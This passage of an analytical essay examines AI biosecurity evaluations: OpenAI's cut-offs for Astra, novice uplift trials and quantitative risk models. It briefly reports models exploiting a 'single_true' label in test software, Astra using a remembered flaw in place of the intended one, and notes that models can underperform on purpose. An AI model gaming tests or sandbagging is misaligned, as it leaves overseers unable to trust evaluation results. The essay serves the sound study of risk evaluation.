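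The three passes are weaker evidence than they seem, though. OpenAI doesn't explain how many cut-offs a model has to cross, or whether some matter more than others. It is also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, those on tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures. Astra would then be above the cut-off on one of the two remaining tests and below it on the other. The three passes also aren't independent. They all come from written questions about laboratory practice, so a model that is good at such questions will tend to pass every test, much as overlapping samples of countries produced similar debt thresholds.

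### Why the 80th percentile?

The High threshold concerns novices, but all four cut-offs are based on experts' performance. OpenAI probably reasoned that a model which troubleshoots better than four in five specialists could advise a novice about as well as a good specialist would. That supports comparing models with experts, but it doesn't favour the 80th percentile over the 60th or the 95th, and OpenAI gives no argument for that choice. The cut-off for the tacit knowledge test is instead the score of a group vote, which is usually more accurate than a typical member of the group.

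A cut-off based on experts also depends on what those experts know. Astra's raw score was only seven points higher on unpublished procedures than on published ones. It failed the published test mainly because the scientists did much better there, with an 80th percentile of 54 percent, compared with 36.4 percent on the unpublished test. A model can therefore cross a cut-off more easily where specialists score poorly, and their poor scores have no obvious connection with danger.

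In the extreme case of the virology test, the experts averaged 22.1 percent under a marking scheme that gives credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. People who miss nearly four in five of these questions still work as virologists, so competent laboratory work can't require a high score.

Moving the cut-off exposed the weakness of the 90 percent debt threshold, but it matters less here. If the virologists' scores follow a bell curve that fits the two published figures (a mean of 22.1 percent and a 78th percentile of 30.8 percent), the median is 22 percent, the 90th percentile is about 37 and the 95th is about 41. Astra scores above all three. According to SecureBio, an earlier model that scored 52 percent had already beaten every expert tested.

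The choice of percentile would have mattered when models first passed through that range. In SecureBio's tests, the scores of OpenAI's leading models rose from 53.5 percent in July 2026 to about 61 percent in November. At that pace, a cut-off at the median would have triggered safeguards about five months before one at the 80th percentile.

The edge of Reinhart and Rogoff's debt bin did damage because people thought growth changed there. OpenAI doesn't claim that danger changes at its High cut-offs. They are useful as conventions because they are public and anyone with access to the questions and the model can check a score against them. But 31 percent is as arbitrary as the edge of a debt bin, and OpenAI has no evidence that a model scoring 32 percent is more dangerous than one scoring 30 percent.

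### Twelve experts and a percentile

Even if the 80th percentile were the right standard, a small panel is not enough to estimate it precisely. Suppose OpenAI picks 12 scientists at random from everyone qualified. The chance that all 12 score below the true 80th percentile is 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7 percent. That is too high for the top score to serve as the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval, so the interval has no upper limit. Its lower limit is the seventh-lowest score, just above the middle of the group.

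With 19 scientists, the interval runs from the twelfth-lowest score to the highest. With 36, it runs from the twenty-fourth-lowest to the third-highest, or roughly 26 to 38 percent on the virologists' bell curve. These intervals assume random selection, which is rare for panels of volunteers or recruits.

Luck in the experts' scores also pushes a high percentile upwards. If all 36 virologists had the same 22.1 percent chance of getting any question right and each answered 30 questions, chance alone would put the 80th percentile of their scores at about 28 percent, not far below the actual cut-off. Giving the same experts more questions would lower the cut-off without any change in what they know.

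SecureBio gave the earlier model's 52 percent a margin of 0.3 points, which covers only variation between runs on the same questions. A fresh set of 322 questions of the same kind could easily move the score by five points.

None of this changes the virology result, because Astra clears that cut-off by more than 20 points. Its score on the test of published procedures is closer to the cut-off. If the 19 scientists' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the lower end of the interval for their 80th percentile would be about 45 percent, the same as Astra's score after the correction for refusals. Astra may therefore have failed that test only because of which 19 scientists OpenAI recruited.

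### Cut-offs for a level no model has reached

At the Critical level, OpenAI worries about experts creating new threats, and it expects biological design to be one of the main bottlenecks. It uses four tests of prediction, three of them new. It set the cut-offs for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls setting each of them "difficult". The fourth test, on gene-therapy carriers, is older, and OpenAI set its cut-off using guidance from internal and external experts. Where OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse, the score below is the better of the two results.

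| What the model has to predict | Measure | Cut-off | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered gene-therapy carriers will work | Rank correlation with laboratory results | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How viruses interact with host cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

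Astra fell short on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. The tests are easier than the real problem. For the human protein, OpenAI argues that a model that does badly on the constrained task probably can't manage open-ended design. This form of argument is sound, and it makes these tests better at ruling out a capability than at establishing it.

OpenAI lists five bottlenecks at this level, including creative ideas, help in the laboratory and automation, but all four tests concern design. As with Google DeepMind's minimal sets of capabilities, a model's failure at one bottleneck is reassuring only if attackers have no other way past it. Here an expert could do the design work with specialised software and use the model for something else. The uplift might then be large even if the model's design scores were low.

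It is also hard to judge how far below the cut-offs Astra is. On gene-therapy carriers it looks close, but scores have barely changed across three successive models (0.528, 0.529 and 0.528). On viral evolution, Astra gave the mutations that occurred about one twenty-fourth of the probability that the cut-off requires, assuming OpenAI averages the error over mutations and uses natural logarithms. Nobody knows how much risk either gap represents, so neither can serve as a measured safety buffer.

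OpenAI reports how many experts it surveyed, but not what it asked them, how widely their answers differed, or whether they knew how current models scored. Experts who know those scores may place a cut-off comfortably above them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that covers both the results and how they inform a developer's decisions.

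A developer can also decline to set a cut-off. OpenAI, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a new test of how much simulated laboratory work a model can do alone. This is more honest than setting a cut-off without evidence, but it leaves no score at which anyone has to act.

### Whether dangerous ability arrives suddenly

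In July, OpenAI gave a reason for setting one of its earlier Critical cut-offs high. Biological experiments take many steps and errors compound, so it expected a "qualitative capability shift" once success at each step passed a fairly high level. This prediction of an abrupt change in capability is a much stronger claim than any OpenAI makes about the 80th percentile, and it bears on an older dispute over whether AI abilities appear suddenly.

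In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected many examples, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities behaved like this, tests of one model would give little warning about the next.

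Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic test might give credit only when every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the improvement looked much smoother.

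The same multiplication applies to a long task. With a success rate of 0.90 per step, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.90 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent. At 0.95 it is about 8 percent, and at 0.99 about 61 percent. A test with partial credit would show a gain of only nine points between the lowest of these rates and the highest. But if the harm requires every step, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, since an attacker who completes only 49 steps has no weapon. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of the steep rise in that score doesn't make the rise less dangerous.

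A curve can be steep without having a break. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each new model halves the error rate per step, starting from 10 percent. Over four upgrades, the chance of completing all 50 steps goes from 0.5 percent to 8, 28, 53 and 73 percent. Risk would rise quickly, but it wouldn't change in kind at any point.

Where the curve climbs also depends on how many steps the task has. To have an even chance of finishing, a model needs to succeed at each step about 93 percent of the time on a 10-step task, 98.6 percent on a 50-step task and 99.7 percent on a 200-step task. A cut-off on a test of single steps therefore depends on a guess about how many steps an attack takes.

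The arithmetic also assumes one attempt at each step. If people notice when a step has failed and can repeat it once, with the same chance of success, a rate of 0.90 per attempt becomes 0.99 per step. Their chance of finishing rises from 0.5 percent to 61 percent with no improvement in the model. Repeats take time and materials, but laboratories do them constantly, so danger could begin at a much lower success rate than the simple formula gives. This is a good reason to test troubleshooting, because a second attempt does little for someone who can't tell what went wrong with the first.

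In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues agreed that small gains in accuracy per step allow models to complete far longer tasks, but found that accuracy fell as a task went on. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though models that reasoned before answering were less prone to this. Raising a model's success rate on a short test to the power of 50 can therefore overstate its chance of completing 50 such steps alone.

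In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained models of the same design from different random starting points. On some tasks, some of the models acquired an ability and others didn't. The odds of acquiring it changed smoothly with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. Developers of the largest models are roughly in that position because they can't afford to train each one many times, so a smooth average trend gives them only limited reassurance about the model they do train.

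The biology results from late 2026 look gradual. SecureBio found "mixed changes" in GPT-6.2 Astra compared with earlier models, without a distinct step up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarised OpenAI's tests of the same model as slightly down at the High level and slightly up at the Critical level. However, most of these tests are short, and their scores could rise slowly while the chance of finishing a long project rose steeply.

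SecureBio's longer tasks are more informative. In one benchmark, an AI agent has to rebuild published biological software from the papers describing it. In results that OpenAI included in its September card, Astra without its safeguards reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same six tasks. But OpenAI's July card listed a score of 85 percent on this benchmark for a version of GPT-5.6 without safeguards, so differences in the tasks or the version tested may affect the scores as much as the difference between the models.

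### Tests that wear out, leak or miss what a model can do

A benchmark is saturated when better models no longer get better scores. GPT-5.6 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures, and OpenAI suspects that saturation and noise explain the drop. Saturation is plausible for the tacit knowledge test, because corrected scores there are already between 80 and 90 percent.

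It is harder to accept for unpublished procedures, where Astra's raw score of 48 percent should leave plenty of room to improve. The remaining questions may be flawed, or refusals may be hiding progress. Or models may have really stopped getting better at this kind of troubleshooting, and OpenAI would be retiring the test because of that finding. OpenAI could find out by having new experts review the questions that every model gets wrong.

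A cut-off can stop being useful before its test does. Scores on the virology test are still rising, and the test still separates stronger models from weaker ones. But every model in the GPT-5.6 family already scored above the 31 percent cut-off, so OpenAI learns nothing new when a model passes it.

Contamination can also raise scores, when a model's training data contains the answers or something close to them. In one cybersecurity task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw OpenAI had set, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that. Two of the four High-level biology tests use unpublished material to avoid contamination. The test on well-known published procedures is more exposed, but it is the one Astra failed, and contamination can't explain a low score. Shortcuts in the wording of the questions don't explain much of Astra's virology score either, since it got 57.8 percent on SecureBio's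 original test and 57.7 percent on a version designed to resist such shortcuts.

OpenAI found a cruder leak in a Critical-level test that it has now retired. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model under development inferred that only one was correct from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". With that clue, a model could guess correctly one time in five without using any biology. In July OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, so random guessing would have solved 59 percent of the problems, almost twice the 30 percent cut-off.

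The released Astra scored zero on this test, lower than it would have scored by picking one protein at random each time. So the score may reflect how many answers Astra assumed it should give more than its ability in biology. OpenAI had based the 30 percent cut-off partly on a survey of 20 experts, but expert advice on where to set the cut-off could not have fixed the test itself.

The other retired test compared a model's DNA designs with those of a free software tool, using a second program to score them. OpenAI became concerned that a model could do well by reproducing the scoring program's errors. Its replacement tests score predictions against unpublished laboratory results, which is a clear improvement. However, a series of scores across several models is the best evidence of how fast an ability is growing, and each new test restarts the series with a new cut-off.

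Scores can also be too low because the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability. This problem is called under-elicitation, and it is why OpenAI treats its results as lower bounds. Removing refusals doesn't solve it. The version of Astra trained not to refuse scored higher than the ordinary one on host cells and viral evolution but lower on the human protein, with 0.35 against 0.40. OpenAI cautiously reports the higher protein score, but a determined user might still get a much higher one.

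Models can also underperform on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. This matters more for OpenAI's judgement that Astra is below Critical in biology, which depends on four low scores, than for its judgement that Astra is High, which depends on high scores. The main doubt about the High judgement is whether a model that answers laboratory questions better than most experts would make a novice any better at laboratory work.

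## Controlled trials of how much AI helps people

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps. Researchers give a model to a random half of their volunteers and set everyone the same task. The two groups should then differ in skill and motivation only by chance, so any gap in success too large for chance to explain is due to the model.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. This depends on what such people can do with the model that they could not do without it. Benchmarks don't test these people or make that comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends uplift studies to find out whether a model can help non-experts troubleshoot.

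### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but no AI tools. The 77 in the second could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants then worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions.

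The five tasks together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, without using dangerous pathogens. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be finishing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with models finished all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

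The secondary results mostly favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without (p = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 62 percent (p = 0.025). That last result is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately. If the four tests were independent and there were no real effect, at least one p-value would be that low about one time in ten.

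Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, more people completed the step with models than without, but the same people pass from one step to the next, so these results are far from independent. After seeing how few people had finished, they added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task with models was 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that models brought a "modest performance benefit" but did not substantially increase completion. The modest benefit seems a fair reading, but the claim about completion is too confident, because the range includes a 2.6-fold increase, which many people would call substantial.

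### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when the effect is real. If the true success rates are p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the number of people each group needs for 80 percent power is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance standard and the 0.84 from the choice of 80 percent power. For success rates of 5 and 10 percent, n is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430.

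| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | about 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because their pilot work suggested success rates of 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. The work proved much harder than that. Given the success rate in the internet-only group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 percent.

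A trial can show that a model is below a threshold only if the whole confidence interval for the model's effect lies below the amount of help that would count as dangerous, so a null result from a small trial isn't enough. If there were 430 people per group and 5 percent of each group succeeded, the interval would extend about three percentage points either side of zero, which excludes a rise to 10 percent. With 77 people per group, it would extend about seven points either side and wouldn't exclude that rise.

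Developers sometimes treat a small null result as reassurance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection admits that the sample was small, that one outlier distorted it and that the result was not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. No group worked without a model, so even a larger trial could not have measured that help.

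### Written plans as the outcome

In most developers' trials, participants produce a written document. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only the internet averaged 25 percent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

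For this trial, Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the model multiplied scores by 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if it multiplied them by 5 or more. Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53, which Anthropic thought was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was the right decision given so little data. If the spread it reported (13 points either way) is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If the internet-only group had averaged 21 percent instead of 25, the same scores from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of 3.0.

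No model could have reached the upper line of 5, because people without the model scored 25 percent and a perfect score would be only a fourfold improvement. Anthropic allowed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since the largest possible gain was 75. A ratio is a poor way to state a limit unless the developer knows roughly how the control group will score.

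*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial by Amazon researchers, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some used the internet alone, some had a model from the start, and some wrote without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved a model.

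Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift beforehand. The model had to raise at least one score by a statistically significant amount, equal to at least a tenth of the score's scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this definition. Amazon then trained the model not to give that kind of help, and on a retest its uplift no longer met the definition.

A tenth of the scale is a conventional threshold, but setting it in advance stopped the company from deciding what counted as material after seeing the results. The rule guards better against false alarms than against missed dangers, because each domain had only 35 to 49 people per group, and a model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would not have qualified.

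### Why trials and benchmarks point different ways

Models beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions at about the time they made no clear difference in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. A trial on computer-based tasks helps explain this difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly 3.4 times. Ten people supplied all the answers to the written questions, so the result depends heavily on how those ten used the models.

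The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49 percent and the novices 25 percent. Novices are bad at getting a model's best answers, and they can't always tell when it is wrong. In the laboratory trial, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct no more often. Forty percent of the people with models never gave a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

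A benchmark score also doesn't account for what people could have found without AI. Gupta and colleagues' experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in 69 percent of the chemical plans that used it, but those plans showed no material uplift. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the group with models did no better than the group without them. Much of a model's help may come from finding the right source.

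*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the laboratory and computer trials and suggests that models help more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but some of the difference between the two results may be due to chance. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval corresponds to a rise from 6.6 to about 17 percent, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues found.

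Hands-on skill may also matter less than people assume. More than half of Hong and colleagues' internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory pilot from 2024 that found no uplift because nearly everyone did well. A trial can't detect uplift on a task that everyone can do without a model, and it needs hundreds of participants to detect uplift on a task that almost no one can do.

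### Comparing several models

Even a large and flawless trial that compared one model with no model could not locate a threshold. It would give only two points on the curve relating a model's ability to how much it helps people, and a straight line, a kink or a jump could fit both. If novices succeeded 5 percent of the time without a model and 20 percent with it, researchers would know that the model helps a great deal, but not whether the help had grown steadily over earlier models or appeared all at once.

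Finding a break requires testing several models of increasing ability on the same task, with enough people using each one. Anthropic came near this design in April 2026, when it compared laboratory protocols that biologists with PhDs had written with help from one of three successive models. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures and found an average of 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. The worse result with Opus 4.6 is probably noise, because each model had only 10 to 12 users, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days while the others had three.

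Two months later Anthropic described an exercise with Claude Mythos 5 in which six two-person teams designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all six teams were equally good, teams with a generalist would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it.

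Researchers outside biology have run the graded design properly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could change the minds of 76,977 British adults on political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model increased persuasion by about 1.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.1 to 2.1). The experiments could include so many people because a conversation lasted only nine minutes on average. A participant in Hong and colleagues' trial worked for up to 156 hours, about as long as a thousand of those conversations.

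A graded laboratory trial might have six groups, one with the internet alone and five with successively better models. Suppose that 5 percent of people succeed in the first three groups and 10 percent in the last three. A straight line would also fit these results fairly well, so distinguishing the step from a line with 80 percent power takes about 630 people per group, or nearly 3,800 in all, if the researchers already know where the step is. They need more people if they have to search for the step, for the same reason that Hansen's search for a debt threshold needed a stricter test.

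Paying 3,800 people for 156 hours each would cost about $18 million at an assumed $30 an hour, not counting laboratory space and staff. That is less than a twentieth of the yearly cost of the hypothetical safeguard in the earlier example, so a large developer could pay for it. Time is a bigger obstacle, because the trial would be 25 times the size of Hong and colleagues', and a single laboratory with their capacity would need almost four years to run it.

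Researchers need fewer participants if they score partial progress instead of counting only complete successes. About 63 people per group are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in a score. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, also recommends measuring success at several points in a procedure. The drawback is that someone then has to assume how partial progress translates into finished weapons.

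No researcher can ethically let participants finish a weapon, so every trial uses a proxy, and each proxy leaves something out. Hong and colleagues tested real laboratory skill with harmless organisms, but they supplied the equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they split the work into unrelated pieces so that nobody practised a complete dangerous process. Written plans can cover every stage of an attack, including getting materials and avoiding the police, but an expert has to guess whether a plan would work. Ordinary professional tasks are the safest to study. They are also the least like an attack, but they are still a good way to learn how AI's help changes as models improve.

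### Results that arrive late

Hong and colleagues ran their last session in August 2025 and published their paper in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, which participants could then use. By publication, the models in the trial were several versions old. If risk doubles every six months, as in the earlier example, it would have doubled between the last session and publication.

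Null results go out of date faster than positive ones, because later models are usually better. The research organisation RAND ran a planning exercise with models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between teams with and without them. Two years later, Anthropic found large gains with a similar design. A positive result mostly stays valid, unless the internet alone improves enough to help people as much as the model did.

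A developer can begin a trial before release, but few will hold back a finished model for the months it takes. The practical alternative is to release the model with safeguards and use the trial's results to decide whether to lift them. A null result would then lead the developer to weaken protection, so the trial has to be large enough to rule out a dangerous amount of help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, urges the company to scale up its trials with people.

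Another way to address the delay is to estimate uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would run trials on a few models, plot how much each model helps people against its score, and use the curve to predict how much a new model would help as soon as it is scored. This would work only if higher scores reliably meant more help, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested 13 models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. People finished tasks about 8 percent faster for each year of progress in the models. On analytical and writing tasks, the models' unaided work was graded at about 3.5 out of 7 for the weakest model and between 5 and 6 for the strongest. The work people did with the models was graded at about 4.3 whichever model they used. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.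 A curve based on the models' unaided grades would therefore have wrongly predicted a large gain in the quality of people's work.

By contrast, in Merali's earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a trial with 300 translators, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the quality of assisted work by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much as the others. How much a more capable model helps therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of task and user.

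Persuasiveness can also differ between models of the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 percentage points apart, slightly more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. Benchmarks might capture such differences better than compute does, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that most public biology tests have quickly become saturated.

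People will also get better at using models, so a curve from 2025 would probably understate how much the same models help a user in 2027. A developer could still use the curve to decide when to run the next trial. If a new model scores within the range of those already tested, the old results are a reasonable first guess at how much it helps. If it scores above them all, the estimate is an extrapolation, and the developer should keep the safeguards in place until it has tested the model with people.

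## Expert judgement and risk models

A trial can show that a model raises novices' success rate from 5 to 10 percent, but not how many people with that much help would attack anyone. Nobody can run an experiment to measure that, so researchers ask experts, as OpenAI did when it set its Critical cut-offs in biology. Researchers can then combine the experts' answers in a risk model, a chain of estimates that starts with a capability and ends with an expected loss.

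### Starting from an acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues propose working backwards along this chain. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold (how much harm it will accept, and how likely), perhaps by using the decision-point formula. Researchers then model the paths from AI capabilities to that harm to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

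Other industries have numerical limits on risk. American aviation regulators say failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A stated limit on risk would let a developer hold different dangers to the same standard. Its thresholds for biology and cyberattacks may now correspond to very different amounts of risk without anyone knowing. A limit would also make it harder for a developer with a finished model ready to sell to decide that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions, and they worry that a firm limit would tempt developers to produce low estimates. They want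 risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

### A chain of four estimates

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four numbers: how many groups would attempt an attack, how often each would try in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. They estimate these numbers for attackers with and without help from AI.

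| Link | Best estimate with AI | Plausible range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that would attack | 10 | 1 to 100 | 60% |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 5% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 2% to 8% | 5% |
| Harm per success | $50 billion | $10 billion to $250 billion | 29% |

Together, the ten groups make one attempt a year. If 1 percent of attempts succeed without AI, the expected loss is $500 million a year. With AI, it is $2 billion. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add no more than $500 million a year to the expected loss. The success rate can then rise only to 2 percent, so the capability threshold should be set where a model doubles an attacker's chance of success. This model exceeds that threshold because it adds $1.5 billion a year.

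If the four errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the true loss could plausibly be up to a factor of 20 above or below $2 billion. A trial that removed all doubt about the success rate would narrow that factor only to 18, while learning the exact number of groups would narrow it to about seven. Developers' tests measure the success rate, so they address little of the uncertainty.

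The capability threshold has the same problem because it depends on how many groups want to attack. If only one group did, the success rate could rise to 11 percent before AI added $500 million a year in expected damage, but with 100 groups it could rise only to 1.1 percent.

The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current models assume independence, usually without good reason. If all four estimates in the example erred in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 200. A company could also exploit the multiplication by halving all four estimates, which would keep them within the ranges in the table but cut the result from $2 billion to $125 million.

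In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied a chain of six estimates to a real danger, an individual or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti put the yearly chance at 0.15 percent, rising to about 1 percent if AI enabled an extra 10 in 100 science and technology graduates to make influenza and helped them plan an attack. The 90 percent range for the higher figure ran from 0.15 to 13 percent. As in the invented example, much of the uncertainty came from how many people would try and how bad the worst outcomes would be.

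Righetti also assumed that these graduates would be twice as likely to try once they knew that AI had improved their chances. No test of a model can measure that effect, because it depends on what potential attackers believe. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the estimates, and their medians were similar, at 0.1 and 0.6 percent. But they had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

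The pattern may not hold for every danger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks and found that all four links contributed about equally to the uncertainty. But most of their estimates came from a language model simulating five experts. Human experts also assessed one of the scenarios, and they disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success. Some of that difference is unavoidable because probabilities, unlike numbers of attackers, can't exceed 100 percent.

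### How forecasts of biological risk have fared

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test that OpenAI also uses.

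Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, later found with SecureBio that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards by these forecasts would have introduced them about five years late.

The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' protections and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

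Once o3 had matched the virologists, anyone who accepted the experts' answers should have moved their estimates towards 1.5 percent. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question about 2028 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was again 0.3 percent. The panels were different, and developers had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime, so the two sets of answers are not necessarily inconsistent. Still, people may react more strongly to a hypothetical test score than to the same score once a model has achieved it.

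Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial before anyone outside the trial knew them. The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would complete the three central tasks with the internet alone, and 27 percent with both the internet and AI models. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

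Experts underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test and overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. Because the errors run in opposite directions, a developer can't correct for them by assuming experts are generally too relaxed or too alarmed.

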